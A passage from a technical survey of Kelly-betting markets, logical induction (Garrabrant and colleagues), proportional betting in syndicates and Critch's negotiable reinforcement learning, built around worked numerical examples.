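Gu and colleagues attribute the losses to Kelly betting's sensitivity to miscalibrated probabilities. That cannot be the whole explanation, because two of the four ruined forecasters also beat the market on log loss. Their wealth should have grown if each bet had settled before they placed the next. They may have been ruined because they bet on several markets at once, or because of how the test treated forecasts of exactly 0 or 1.

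Kagan and co-authors also ran a small trial with real money, in which Google's Gemini 3 traded on Kalshi for 26 days and turned $200 into $360.67. Without its three best and three worst trades, the return drops from 80 to 24 per cent. The trial shows that the method can make a profit after fees, which came to $26, but it was too short to show that the model forecasts well. Kagan works for Kalshi's research arm.

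In real markets, a trader's wealth depends on stake sizes, fees and timing as well as forecasts. Like differences in patience in Blume and Easley's model, the first three multiply wealth by a factor unrelated to accuracy. Some people also bet for fun or out of loyalty to a team. Prices may still be accurate, but the bound on the market's loss relative to its best forecaster no longer holds.

The price may also reflect someone's wish for profit. Zhu, Soen and colleagues (2024), in *Online Learning in Betting Markets*, study a bookmaker who sets the price for a crowd of Kelly bettors. Let g be the bookmaker's own probability and p̄ the bettors' mean belief. If the prices of the two outcomes add up to 1, the bookmaker expects to earn, per unit of the bettors' wealth,

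(q − g)(p̄ − q)/(q(1 − q)).

A bookmaker with forecast g expects a profit only when the price is strictly between g and the bettors' mean belief p̄. The bookmaker expects to earn nothing by quoting p̄, the price a prediction market of Kelly traders would reach. With g at 0.5 and p̄ at 0.7, the most profitable price is 0.604, where the odds are the geometric mean of the odds at g and p̄.

### Contests between forecasting models

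A contest between computer models can meet the conditions that real markets violate, because it can exclude fees, outside income and recreational betting, and the organiser can set every model's stake to the Kelly amount. *Kelly Betting as Bayesian Model Evaluation* (Beuoy, 2026) proposes using such contests to score forecasts that change over time, such as the chance that a team will win a game in progress.

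Each model starts with an equal bankroll. Whenever the models update their forecasts, they trade with one another at the price that clears the market. Between updates, their holdings change in value. If a model gave the event a probability of p when the price was q, and the price then moves to q′, its bankroll is multiplied by

q′p/q + (1 − q′)(1 − p)/(1 − q).

When the event is certain to occur, q′ is 1 and the formula reduces to p/q, the usual factor from Bayes' rule. The formula extends the rule to news that only makes the event more or less likely, so a model's share of the money acts as a running posterior weight before anyone knows the result.

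In Beuoy's example, Bob and Alice forecast a basketball game at the start of each quarter. Bob gives the home team an 80, 50, 50 and 80 per cent chance of winning, while Alice gives it 50, 50, 80 and 80. The home team wins. Each of them said 80 twice and 50 twice, so they have the same average log loss and the same average squared loss.

The Kelly contest gives Alice and Bob different results. They start with equal bankrolls and trade at 0.65. When Bob drops to 50 per cent, the price falls to 0.50 and his share of their combined money falls to 0.45. Alice then moves to 80 per cent, and Bob does the same a quarter later, which leaves his share at 0.41. Since they now agree, they close their bets, and the final result no longer affects either of them.

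Beuoy tested the method on a simulated game like volleyball, in which the winner is the first side to reach 100 points with a lead of at least two. One model always used a team's true chance of winning each point, and the other was wrong in some way. The table shows how often each method ranked the correct model higher after a single game, over 10,000 games per row.

| The wrong model | Kelly contest | Average log loss | Average squared loss |
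|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes 0.53 a point when the truth is 0.50 | 55.1% | 49.9% | 49.9% |
| Assumes 0.50 a point when the truth is 0.53 | 76.3% | 80.5% | 80.5% |
| Reacts to the last ten points | 96.0% | 73.1% | 80.2% |
| Drifts at random | 74.4% | 57.6% | 58.3% |

The contest is best at detecting models that change their forecasts for no good reason. Such a model tends to buy after its forecast has risen too far and sell after it has fallen too far, losing money to the steadier model each time. An average of losses doesn't depend on the order of the forecasts, so it doesn't reveal this pattern.

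Carrying bankrolls from one game to the next helps further. Beuoy compared 110 pairs of correct and incorrect point probabilities between 0.45 and 0.55. After one game, the Kelly contest was more accurate than the averages for 50 pairs and less accurate for 46. After five games, it was more accurate for 98 and less accurate for 11. After 50 games, many pairs were tied, and the contest was less accurate for only two.

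Beuoy also mentions work by Sethi and colleagues (2025), who had models of the 2024 US elections bet at Polymarket's prices instead of against each other. When models set the price among themselves, their scores before the result depend on how the other models' forecasts change. If every model makes the same error, the first to make it profits at the others' expense until the event settles the bets. Beuoy's simulations all included a correct model, but a contest between real election models may not.

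## Logical induction: a market that prices unproved statements

The contracts considered so far depend on events in the world, such as an election or a football match. A contract can also pay 1 if a mathematical statement is true. The answer is fixed in advance, and a trader may be unsure of it only because working it out takes time. This kind of doubt is called logical uncertainty, and Bayes' rule does not help with it.

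*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, because any statement implies every truth of arithmetic. Under the laws of probability, a statement is at least as probable as anything that implies it. A perfect Bayesian must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, without doing any calculation.

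Programs that search for proofs have the same problem. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, discusses FairBot, a program that cooperates with another program if it can prove that the other will cooperate. If FairBot doesn't find a proof within its time limit, it cannot treat the other's cooperation as likely instead.

One remedy is to apply the laws of probability only to implications that someone has already proved, but this leaves open how to price a statement before the relevant implications are proved. *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that no computable probability distribution is consistent with a sufficiently rich theory, so a program that prices every statement of arithmetic will always have some incoherent prices. Garrabrant and colleagues accept this and require only that no efficient trader can profit from the errors without limit.

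### When a trader exploits the prices

In a logical induction market, a deductive process publishes proved statements day by day. In the standard example, by day n it has published every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for whole numbers) with a proof of at most n characters. The market quotes a price q for every statement each day.

The traders are programs. On day n, a trader submits a rule that sets how many shares of each sentence it will buy or sell, based on the prices through day n. The rule must be continuous, so a tiny change in price can change the order only slightly. A trader is efficient if the time it needs to write its rule grows no faster than some polynomial in n, such as n².

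Some shares never pay out, because the axioms neither prove nor refute every sentence. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore value a trader's holdings in every plausible world. A plausible world labels each sentence true or false, consistently with the rules for "and", "or" and "not", and makes everything published so far true. A trader exploits the market if the value of its holdings, taken over all days and all plausible worlds, has a lower bound but no upper bound. A market that no efficient trader exploits is a logical inductor.

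Suppose the market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 0.50, and a trader buys one share a day. If the deductive process publishes the statement on day 10, the trader's holdings are never worth less than −4.50, their value on day 9 in a world where the statement is false. By day 1,000 they are worth 500 in every plausible world, and their value keeps growing, so the trader exploits the market.

A trader can also profit from sentences that are never proved or disproved. Suppose the axioms prove "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ alone. A trader who buys ten shares of φ at 0.20 and ten of ψ at 0.30 pays 5. Once the process publishes "φ or ψ", the shares are worth at least 10 in every plausible world.

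The trader's gains don't have to be certain either. If the price of an undecidable sentence fell towards zero, a trader could buy one share at a price below 1/2, another below 1/4, and so on. It would spend less than 1 in total, while the value of its holdings would grow without limit in the worlds where the sentence is true. A logical inductor's price for such a sentence therefore stays above some positive number and, by the same argument, below some number less than 1.

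The restriction to efficient traders is essential. For any trading program that always returns an exact position, *Computable Countermarkets and the Limits of Universal Trading* (Svozil, 2026) constructs a computable series of prices that defeats it. The price program runs the trader's code and moves against each position. Another trader may profit from the same prices, so the construction needs a different series for each trader. Logical induction requires a single series that withstands all efficient traders.

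Svozil also proves that if a computable price program never leaves the price unchanged, some computable trader profits in every period by running that program one step ahead. A trader with unlimited computing time could exploit a logical inductor in a similar way, by calculating each distant digit of π and buying only the true statements about it. The inductor is safe from efficient traders because it uses more computing time than they do.

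### From a list of traders to a price

The paper proves that logical inductors exist by constructing one. The algorithm starts with a list of all efficient traders. No general method can tell whether a program runs in polynomial time, so the list pairs every program with every polynomial time limit and stops the program when it reaches the limit. If the program hasn't produced a valid order by then, it doesn't trade that day. Trader k on the list starts trading on day k.

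Next, a routine called the budgeter caps each trader's losses. Suppose a trader has a budget of 1, and in the worst plausible world its holdings are already worth −0.60. If today's order could lose another 0.80 in that world, the budgeter halves the order. Because the full order would have broken the limit, the budgeter also blocks all the trader's later orders. It doesn't change the orders of a trader that never risks its whole budget.

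A budget of 1 might stop a trader that would have lost 30 before making a fortune, and nobody knows in advance how much each trader needs. The algorithm therefore runs a copy of every trader with every whole-number budget b. A trading firm adds up the copies' orders, giving trader k's copy with budget b a weight of

2^(−k−b).

The weights add up to 1. Since each copy can lose at most b, the firm can lose at most Σ b 2^(−k−b) = 2. If trader k could exploit the prices while losing less than b, its copy's gains would grow without limit. The firm would receive a fixed fraction of those gains and lose at most 2 on everything else, so it would exploit the prices too. So it is enough to find prices that the firm cannot exploit.

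The market maker receives the firm's rule before setting the day's prices, so it can choose prices at which the firm can't profit. For a single sentence, let x(q) be the number of shares the firm would buy at price q, with negative values for sales. Suppose we adjust the price from q to q + x(q), stopping at 0 or 1 if the result would go beyond them. Because x is continuous, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees a price that this adjustment leaves unchanged. At that price the firm either doesn't trade, buys at 1 or sells at 0, and none of these can earn a profit. The theorem also covers any finite number of sentences at once.

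The exact fixed-point prices may not be fractions, so the market maker searches through lists of fractions until it finds prices at which the firm's order on day n gains at most 2^(−n) in any world. The firm's total gain is then at most 1, so it cannot exploit the market. It follows that no efficient trader can either.

If trading rules could be discontinuous, the method would fail on sentences about the prices themselves. For example, a sentence might be true exactly when its own price today is below 0.50. A trader that bought one share at any price below 0.50 and sold one at any other price would profit whatever price the market maker set. A continuous rule that buys at low prices and sells at high ones must trade nothing at some price in between. The market maker can set that price, which will be very close to 0.50.

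### One mispricing, day by day

An example with two traders shows how trading corrects a wrong price. Suppose the deductive process has just published a sentence φ, and only traders 1 and 3 trade it. Trader 1 always sells q shares, as if φ were false. Trader 3 always buys 1 − q shares. Over all budgets, the copies of trader 1 have a total weight of 1/2 and those of trader 3 have 1/8. Their orders cancel when (1 − q)/8 = q/2, so the price starts at 0.20.

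The sentence is true in every plausible world, so each share is worth 1. Trader 1 sells 0.20 shares a day at 0.20 each, losing 0.16 a day. After six days it has lost 0.96, and on the seventh the copy with a budget of 1 spends what it has left. The other copies of trader 1 have a total weight of 1/4, so the price rises to 0.33. It rises again whenever another copy runs out of money.

| Days | Smallest budget among the remaining sellers | Price |
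|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 8–10 | 2 | 0.33 |
| 12–14 | 3 | 0.50 |
| 16–19 | 4 | 0.67 |
| 21–25 | 5 | 0.80 |
| 27–35 | 6 | 0.89 |

On the days missing from the table, one copy is spending the last of its budget, and the price is between the two levels. The price keeps approaching 1, but more and more slowly, because the remaining sellers lose less each day.

Trader 3's profit comes entirely from trader 1. With the firm's weights, the copies of trader 1 can lose at most 1 in total. Trader 3 has a weight of 1/8, so it can never gain more than 8. If the price had stayed at 0.20, it would have gained 0.64 a day forever.

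### What follows from the criterion

Many properties of logical inductors have proofs of the same form. If the prices lacked the property, some efficient trader could exploit them.

The price of every sentence converges. If it kept moving between 0.40 and 0.60, a trader could exploit the market by repeatedly buying low and selling high, as long as it limited its holdings. If it bought 10 shares in the first cycle, 100 in the second, 1,000 in the third and so on, its possible losses would have no limit, and its profits would not count as exploitation.

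The limiting prices are coherent, meaning that they form a probability distribution over all the worlds consistent with the axioms. The price of a theorem goes to 1, the price of a refutable sentence goes to 0, and if two sentences exclude each other, the price of "one or the other" goes to the sum of their limiting prices.

Coherence in the limit is easy to achieve on its own. For provable sentences, a program could get the right limits by pricing everything at 0 and raising each theorem's price to 1 once it found a proof. Garrabrant and colleagues put more weight on how early a logical inductor recognises patterns. If an efficient program writes down one theorem a day, φ_1, φ_2 and so on, the price of φ_n on day n approaches 1 as n grows, even if the proof of φ_n won't appear for millions of days.

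For example, a slow computer program might always output 0, 1 or 2, although no general proof of this exists. Running the program on input n proves the claim for that input, but takes longer and longer as n grows. A trader can buy a share in one of these claims whenever the price is below 0.90, wait for the proof, and then buy another. It holds at most one unsettled share at a time, so its possible loss is bounded. If the price fell below 0.90 infinitely often, its gains would be unlimited. The market must therefore learn the pattern from past cases and price new claims highly before anyone can check them.

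Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan, who often stated results without proof. After verifying enough of them, Hardy could believe the next one before proving it.

If a sequence of statements has no pattern that an efficient trader can use, the market learns how often the statements are true. For example, if distant digits of π are hard to predict, the market prices the claim that a particular one is a 7 at about 0.10 until someone calculates that digit.

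Logical inductors are also calibrated in a limited sense. Among the sentences in a sequence that the market prices close to 0.80, the proportion that are true converges to about 80 per cent if it converges at all. It may not converge if many sentences depend on the same unknown fact. In the paper's example, the first sentence depends on one distant digit of π, the next 10 on another, the next 100 on a third and the next 1,000 on a fourth. A price of 0.50 is right for each sentence on its own, but the overall proportion of true sentences swings widely with every new block. In such cases, the theorem guarantees only that the average error returns close to zero infinitely often. The guarantee is stronger if traders can learn whether earlier sentences were true before the market prices the next one.

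### No useful deadline

These results hold only in the long run, and the criterion puts no limit on how long that is. Changing the prices on any finite number of days doesn't affect whether a market is a logical inductor, so a logical inductor's prices could be nonsense for the first million years.

No computable formula can give a deadline either. Suppose a program could calculate, for every sentence and every price level below 1, a day after which the price must be above that level if the sentence is provable. Anyone could then test whether a sentence is provable by searching for a proof while watching its price. If the sentence is provable, the search will eventually find a proof. If it is unprovable, its price stays away from 1, so the price will eventually be below some level after that level's deadline, which shows that no proof exists. This test would decide provability in arithmetic,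 which no program can do.

The algorithm is also extremely slow. To check one set of prices, the market maker may have to consider every way of labelling the traded sentences true or false. There are about 10³⁰ ways to label 100 sentences, and the market maker may have to check a vast number of price sets. Garrabrant and colleagues call the method "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

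### Compared with the Kelly market

The starting budgets act like a prior. Trader k's copies together start with 2^(1−k) of the firm's total budget of 2, a share of 2^(−k). Traders near the top of the list therefore begin with far more influence, although the order of the list is arbitrary.

In logical induction, the traders' shares of the money don't follow Bayes' rule, because the traders don't have to maximise expected log wealth. Many don't have a probability for the sentences they trade. One trader in the paper compares the price of φ with that of "not not φ", buys the cheaper one and sells the other. It profits from inconsistent prices without assigning φ a probability. The price is therefore not a wealth-weighted average of beliefs, and a trader's share of the money is not the posterior weight of a hypothesis.

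Full Kelly traders could not simply replace the traders in logical induction. A Kelly market can handle news that partly settles a question only because its traders divide their wealth among all the possible outcomes according to a coherent probability distribution. In logical induction, the outcomes are complete worlds consistent with arithmetic, and no program can compute a coherent distribution over them.

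Both markets limit how much any trader can win. A full Kelly trader who starts with a share w_i of the wealth can multiply their money by at most 1/w_i. In Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm, the firm gains at most 1 and the other copies lose at most 2, so trader k's copy with budget b can never gain more than

3 × 2^(k+b).

This bound holds on every day, so the algorithm gives a finite guarantee that the criterion alone does not. But the bound can be enormous, about 7.6 × 10³⁰ for trader 100 with a budget of 1. If this trader keeps finding true statements priced at 0.90 and buys one share each time, this mispricing could recur about 7.6 × 10³¹ times before the trader reached the bound. If the trader instead staked nearly all its money each time, as a Kelly trader would on a near-certainty, it would reach the bound after about 700 purchases. This kind of reinvestment produces the logarithm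 in the Kelly market's bound.

When the price is between 0 and 1, the algorithm's market maker does nearly the same job as the Kelly market's auctioneer, because the fixed point is a price at which the firm's internal orders cancel. But its prices are only approximate, so unlike the auctioneer it can lose up to 2^(−n) on day n and up to 1 in total.

### Changing beliefs without new evidence

A logical inductor's price for a sentence can change on a day when the deductive process outputs nothing relevant, whereas a Bayesian mixture changes a statement's probability only when an observation arrives. The price may change because a new trader has joined the firm, or because an old one has used its longer computing time to detect a pattern.

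A Bayesian with a coherent prior cannot learn anything from the result of a calculation. Treating the result as an observation requires a prior probability for each possible result, and a coherent prior already gives the correct one a probability of 1.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey had already argued for a wider view of learning, which he called radical probabilism. He described it as "probabilities all the way down" (quoted in Huttegger, *Radical Probabilism*, 2017). On this view, a person can change their beliefs without becoming certain of anything. Someone who glimpses a piece of cloth by candlelight may raise their probability that it is green from 0.30 to 0.60 without being able to state what they learned.

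Any such change can be described afterwards as an application of Bayes' rule. For example, the rule would move a probability from 0.30 to 0.60 given evidence 3.5 times as likely if the cloth is green as if it is not. Unless a probability rises from zero, some imaginary evidence always fits the change. Describing a change in this way therefore does not show that it was reasonable, and radical probabilism needs some other test to tell good changes from bad ones.

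In logical induction, traders can profit from any price change they can predict. If the market regularly priced one kind of statement at 0.30 and raised it to 0.60 a week later, a trader could buy early and sell late. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, in the long run, today's price for each sentence in an efficiently generated sequence approaches the market's current expectation of that sentence's later price. A Bayesian's probabilities also have this property, but the market's prices have it without Bayes' rule.

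The traders play the bookmaker's role in a Dutch book made over time, but they don't know in advance how beliefs will change. A trader that buys at 0.40 and waits to sell at 0.60 may be left with losing shares if the price never rises again. The possibility of such trades still forces prices to converge, because each trader risks a bounded amount and would gain without limit if the price kept swinging.

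A logical inductor also learns to trust its later prices. Roughly, given that its later price for a sentence will be above 0.95, its present estimate for that sentence is at least 0.95. The theorem behind this result allows for sentences about their own later prices. Suppose a sentence is true exactly when its price next week will be below 0.50. If that price will be at least 0.50, the sentence is false, so the market correctly assigns a price near zero to the sentence being true and having a price of at least 0.50 next week.

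### Whether every logical inductor is a market

Garrabrant and colleagues use a market to construct one logical inductor. In *Markets are Universal for Logical Induction*, John Wentworth argues that a suitable market could produce the prices of any logical inductor, however it works inside.

Suppose an efficient trader T faces a given series of prices. Wentworth adds a balancing trader, M, whose order is always the opposite of T's. Purchases then equal sales at the given prices, so a market containing T and M could have produced those prices. This would work for any prices if M had unlimited money. With a limited budget, M goes broke if T gains without limit. But if T cannot exploit the prices, its gains are bounded, so M can trade forever with a large enough budget. To include all efficient traders, M takes the opposite of their combined order.

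The last step needs more care than the post gives it. Wentworth requires the traders' total budget to be finite, which limits their combined losses. But M's losses depend on the traders' possible combined gains, which may be infinite even if each trader's gains are bounded. The argument still works if the traders with the largest possible gains start with small enough weights. Wentworth leaves the choice of budgets open, so this is allowed, but the weights 2^(−k−b) may not work for every logical inductor.

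A commenter on the post objects that the original algorithm has a firm on one side and no trader on the other. The commenter adds that the opposite of an efficient trader is also an efficient trader, so the list already contains it. But a trader and its opposite will usually have different weights, and a balancing trader is still needed to reproduce a particular series of prices.

Wentworth compares the result to theorems showing that any agent with certain properties can be represented as maximising expected utility. He takes the result as a reason to model some agents as markets of smaller agents. It only weakly supports this, because M is built from the prices it is supposed to explain and may be as complicated as the logical inductor itself. As Wentworth acknowledges, a system can have the same prices as a market without containing any traders.

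### From prices to decisions

A logical inductor sets prices but doesn't choose actions. An agent that does choose sees the result of the action it takes and usually learns nothing about the alternatives. If it never tries an option, a contract on that option's result never settles, and the contract's price can stay wrong forever.

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, extend the approach to agents that repeatedly make decisions, such as bets on digits of π or moves in games against other agents, but cannot work out all the relevant logical facts. Hypotheses replace traders, and each one recommends decisions and predicts the reward for following its recommendations. A rational agent in their sense tests every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follows those whose predictions of high rewards prove accurate.

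One way to picture this is as an auction in which each hypothesis recommends an action and bids the reward it predicts. The agent takes the highest bidder's recommended action, and that bidder pays its bid and receives the actual reward. A hypothesis that predicts 0.90 when the actual reward is 0.50 loses 0.40 each time, so a starting budget of 2 runs out after five decisions. One that correctly predicts 0.70 breaks even and can keep bidding. Small regular allowances would let failed hypotheses bid again, in case they do better on later problems.

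A hypothesis's money in such an auction measures whether it has kept its promises, not the probability it assigned to the results. A hypothesis doesn't need to assign probabilities at all.

An agent can keep testing forever with little loss of reward. If it tests only on decisions 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, it makes 100 tests in 10,000 decisions. With rewards between 0 and 1, these tests lower its average reward by at most 0.01, assuming that a bad choice affects only the current decision. If a single test could do permanent damage, trying every hypothesis would be a poor rule.

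Games make the problem harder because each agent's reward depends on what the others predict it will do. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a folk theorem for the strategies their agents can converge to. A folk theorem shows that repeated play can sustain a wide range of outcomes, typically any that gives each player at least what they could secure alone. Two agents that both meet the standard may therefore end up cooperating, or they may reach an outcome that is worse for both.

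## Groups that share a budget: proportional betting and bargains between beliefs

So far, each trader has bet their own money. Members of a family, partnership or investment syndicate may instead share one budget but disagree about the chances. If they all want to maximise expected log wealth, their bets add up to the bet of one person with one set of beliefs. Most other groups do not behave like one person, and if the members also want different things, they have to bargain over whose goals come first.

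### One trader in place of many

At a price of q, a full Kelly trader with wealth W_i and belief p_i buys W_i(p_i − q)/(q(1 − q)) contracts. Take any group of these traders, with total wealth W and a wealth-weighted average belief of m = Σ W_i p_i/W. Adding up their purchases gives

Σ W_i(p_i − q)/(q(1 − q)) = W(m − q)/(q(1 − q)).

A single full Kelly trader with wealth W and belief m would buy the same amount at every price, whether or not the market clears there. Economists call this imaginary person a representative trader.

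The representation of the group as a single trader still holds after the result is known. If the event occurs, the group's wealth is multiplied by m/q and member i's wealth by p_i/q, so member i's share of the group's wealth is multiplied by p_i/m, which doesn't depend on the price. This is Bayes' rule within the group, so the representative trader updates their belief as a Bayesian would, with the members as hypotheses.

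Suppose traders A and C, who believe 0.8 and 0.2, share a budget and trade with B, who believes 0.5. All three start with equal wealth. A and C have an average belief of 0.5, so they place no bet with B at the opening price of 0.50. If the event occurs, A has four times as much money as C, and their average belief, weighted by wealth, rises to 0.68. To B, they look like one trader with two thirds of the money whose belief has risen from 0.50 to 0.68. The next price is 2/3 × 0.68 + 1/3 × 0.5 = 0.62, the same as if they had traded separately.

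Traders with constant absolute risk aversion also have a representative, as Pennock and Wellman prove for a contract on a single event. Its belief is the geometric average of the traders' beliefs, and its risk tolerance, 1/a, is the sum of their tolerances. It therefore takes more risk than any member with the same belief would. For example, two traders with a = 1 and beliefs of 0.8 and 0.5 buy as much as one trader with a = 0.5 and a belief of 0.667. But this representative learns from results only if its members do, because the members' demand does not depend on their wealth.

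### When a group can act like one person

Wilson (1968), in *The theory of syndicates*, studied groups that make a joint decision under uncertainty and share the payoff. Amershi and Stoeckenius (1981), in *Wilson's Theory of Syndicates Revisited*, restate his test for whether such a group acts like one person. Suppose the group receives a payoff of x in state k. Member i gives that state a probability of p_ik and receives z_i of the payoff. If the division is efficient, there are fixed weights v_i for which

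v_i p_ik u_i′(z_i)

is the same for every member, where u_i′ is the member's marginal utility. Otherwise, they could all gain by exchanging money in one state for money in another. Call the common value μ. The group acts like one person if μ is the product of one factor that depends only on the payoff and another that depends only on the state. The first factor is then the group's marginal utility, and the second is proportional to its probability for the state.

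With log utility, u_i′(z_i) is 1/z_i, so z_i = v_i p_ik/μ. The members' shares add up to x, which gives

μ = (1/x) Σ v_i p_ik.

The factor 1/x is the marginal utility of someone with log utility, and Σ v_i p_ik is an average of the members' beliefs. Member i receives a fraction v_i p_ik/Σ_j v_j p_jk of the payoff, which is a posterior weight. People with log utility who divide a payoff efficiently therefore divide it by Bayes' rule, even without a market.

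The test fails in another of Amershi and Stoeckenius's examples, where one member has log utility, the other's utility is the square root of their share, and their beliefs differ. An efficient division gives more of the payoff to the member who thought the state more likely, so that member's attitude to risk dominates. At a payoff of 6, the group's relative risk aversion is 0.95 in a state that the square-root member thinks a fifth as likely as the other member does. It is 0.61 in a state that the square-root member thinks 1.8 times as likely, so no single utility function fits both states.

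Wilson concluded that a group with different beliefs acts like one person if and only if, in every state, each member's share is a linear function of the payoff. Amershi and Stoeckenius agree that linear sharing is sufficient, but they show with a counterexample that it is not necessary. Two members have log utility and different beliefs, and a third has square-root utility and holds the average of their beliefs. Because the two log-utility members together act like one person with the third member's belief, all three also act like one person, even though their shares are not linear. If either log-utility member leaves, the remaining two do not act like one person.

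The published version, *The Theory of Syndicates and Linear Sharing Rules* (Amershi and Stoeckenius, 1983), proves a narrower result. Linear sharing is necessary if every possible subgroup must also act like one person, or if the group must pass the test whatever its members believe.

A group that passes may still disagree about what to do, because the representative's belief depends on the weights v_i. Suppose two members with log utility assign probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 to an event, and are considering a small project that returns double its cost if the event occurs and nothing otherwise. The group's belief is 0.68 if the first member has 80 per cent of the weight and 0.32 if the first member has 20 per cent, and the project looks good only in the first case. The members must therefore agree on the weights before they can decide on the project.

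Pratt and Zeckhauser (1989), in *The Impact of Risk Sharing on Efficient Decision*, work out which groups can choose a project first and agree on how to divide the payoff later. Several families of utility, including log utility, allow this when the members agree about the probabilities, but only constant absolute risk aversion allows it when they disagree. Any other group will sometimes accept a gamble between two projects even though it would reject either project on its own. They compare this to a couple choosing between a tennis holiday in the Bahamas and a shopping trip to Paris. Each would rather stay at home than go on the other's trip, but both may prefer tossing a coin between the trips to staying at home.

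A Kelly market avoids this problem by fixing the weights in advance, since each trader's weight is their share of the wealth.

### Betting in proportion to belief

A group can fix its weights in the same way if each member owns a definite share of the common budget. Suppose Rosa and Tom have 100 dollars each and can bet on a coin at even odds. Rosa gives heads a probability of 0.6 and Tom gives it 0.1. Both are full Kelly bettors, so Rosa puts 60 dollars on heads and 40 on tails, which is a net bet of 20 dollars on heads. Tom makes a net bet of 80 dollars on tails.

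Nora has 200 dollars and thinks Rosa and Tom are equally likely to be right. Her probability of heads is 0.35, so she bets a net 60 dollars on tails, equal to the sum of Rosa's and Tom's bets. Suppose the coin lands heads.

| | Rosa | Tom | Rosa and Tom together | Nora |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money at the start | 100 | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| Net bet | 20 on heads | 80 on tails | 60 on tails | 60 on tails |
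| Money after heads | 120 | 20 | 140 | 140 |
| New probability of heads | 0.6 | 0.1 | 37/70 | 37/70 |
| Next net bet | 24 on heads | 16 on tails | 8 on heads | 8 on heads |

Rosa gave heads six times the probability that Tom did, so Nora now gives Rosa a weight of 6/7 and Tom 1/7. Her new probability is 6/7 × 0.6 + 1/7 × 0.1 = 37/70, or about 0.529. Rosa and Tom still hold their original beliefs, but Rosa now owns 6/7 of their money, so their average belief, weighted by wealth, is also 37/70.

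Rosa and Tom could get the same results by making one joint bet with the house and another with each other. They first bet 60 dollars on tails from their common budget, each contributing 30. They then bet 50 dollars against each other at even odds, with Rosa taking heads. If the coin lands heads, the joint bet leaves them with 70 dollars each, and Tom pays Rosa 50, so she ends with 120 and he ends with 20. If it lands tails, the joint bet leaves them with 130 each, and Rosa pays Tom 50, so she ends with 80 and he ends with 180.

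A member's wealth is multiplied by p_i/q, which is the product of m/q and p_i/m. The factor m/q is what the group earns from the house on its joint bet, and it determines how much money the group has. The factor p_i/m comes from the internal bet and updates each member's share of that money by Bayes' rule. It does not contain q, so the members' relative influence does not depend on the house's odds.

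This assumes that the house charges no fee. If the house pays only 0.95 dollars for each dollar won, staking 60 on heads and 40 on tails leaves Rosa with 117 dollars after heads and 78 after tails. If she cancels the opposing bets first and stakes only 17.89 on heads, she has 117 after heads and 82.11 after tails.

This smaller stake maximises Rosa's expected log wealth, and it can also be described as a bargain between imaginary claimants, one for each outcome. Each claimant owns Rosa's money only if their outcome occurs. John Nash proposed that bargainers should maximise the product of their gains. If each gain is raised to the power of the claimant's probability, the logarithm of the product is Rosa's expected log wealth.

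Two people can similarly save on fees by betting against each other. Acting alone, Rosa would stake 17.89 on heads and Tom 79.47 on tails. If they bet 17.89 against each other without a fee, Tom needs to stake only 61.58 with the house. But Nora, as a single Kelly bettor, would stake 56.32, so the group's separate decisions no longer add up to hers once there is a fee.

The alternative to proportional betting is to let the majority control the whole budget and put all of it on the outcome they think more likely. The result then depends on how people form groups. Suppose five people have 100 dollars each. Two give heads a probability of 0.6 and three give it 0.1. If they vote as individuals, all 500 dollars go on tails. But the two who favour heads could form a bloc with one of the others, in which all three vote as the bloc's majority decides. The bloc would outvote the remaining two, and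 all the money would go on heads. Under proportional betting, 150 dollars go on heads and 350 on tails, with or without the bloc.

Proportional betting gives up some expected profit for this. By Nora's beliefs, putting all 200 dollars on tails would leave her with an average of 260, compared with 218 from her Kelly bet, but it would leave her with nothing 35 per cent of the time.

### Sharing a machine between different goals

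People who share a machine or an institution may disagree about both the facts and what it should achieve. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) considers two parties who disagree about both, such as a couple buying a household robot or two nations building a powerful AI system. They agree in advance on a plan for what the machine will do after any series of observations. The plan is Pareto-optimal if no other plan would be better for one party without being worse for the other, where each party judges by its own beliefs.

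Let U_i be party i's utility, and let E_i be an expected value calculated from party i's beliefs. The parties can also choose between plans at random, so if two pairs of expected utilities are possible, every mixture of them is too. It follows that any Pareto-optimal plan maximises

w_1 E_1[U_1] + w_2 E_2[U_2]

for some weights w_1 and w_2 that are not negative and add up to 1. In this formula, w_i is a starting weight on party i's goals and not a share of wealth.

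Now let P_i(o) be the probability that party i gives to a series of observations o. Dividing each expected value according to what the machine might observe turns the sum into

Σ_o (w_1 P_1(o) E_1[U_1 | o] + w_2 P_2(o) E_2[U_2 | o]).

The plan can specify different actions after each series of observations, so it has to make the best choice for each one. After observing o, the machine must therefore give party i's expected utility a weight proportional to

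w_i P_i(o).

If the machine's earlier actions affect its observations, P_i(o) is the probability given those actions. The same argument works for any number of parties.

Suppose two parties start with equal weights, and one gives an event a probability of 0.9 while the other gives it 0.5. If the event occurs, their weights are in the ratio 0.45 to 0.25, which rescales to 0.643 and 0.357. If it does not occur, the rescaled weights are 0.167 and 0.833.

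These numbers follow Bayes' rule and determine whose goals the machine serves. They do not measure how likely each party is to be right about what the machine should do. A party that predicts observations well gets more of what it wants, even if its skill at prediction is unrelated to the merit of its goals. The machine uses each party's own beliefs to judge what would serve that party, so it does not form a common forecast. In a market, a good forecaster gains influence over the price, which may improve the forecast for everyone. Here, a good forecaster wins a bet with the other parties, which need not benefit anyone else.

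The two kinds of weight coincide in one case, when the machine only divides a sum of money between parties with log utility. It then maximises Σ w_i P_i(o) ln z_i, where z_i is party i's share, so it divides the money in proportion to w_i P_i(o), just as the efficient group with log utility does. In the example, the party that said 0.9 would receive 64.3 per cent of the money.

With other utilities, a small change in weight can completely change the allocation. In Critch's example, a robot divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares about its colour, but Alice is 90 per cent sure that the robot will see red, while Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will see green. If the robot gives Alice the whole cake when it sees red and Bob the whole cake when it sees green, each expects a utility of 27. An equal split would give each only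 20.

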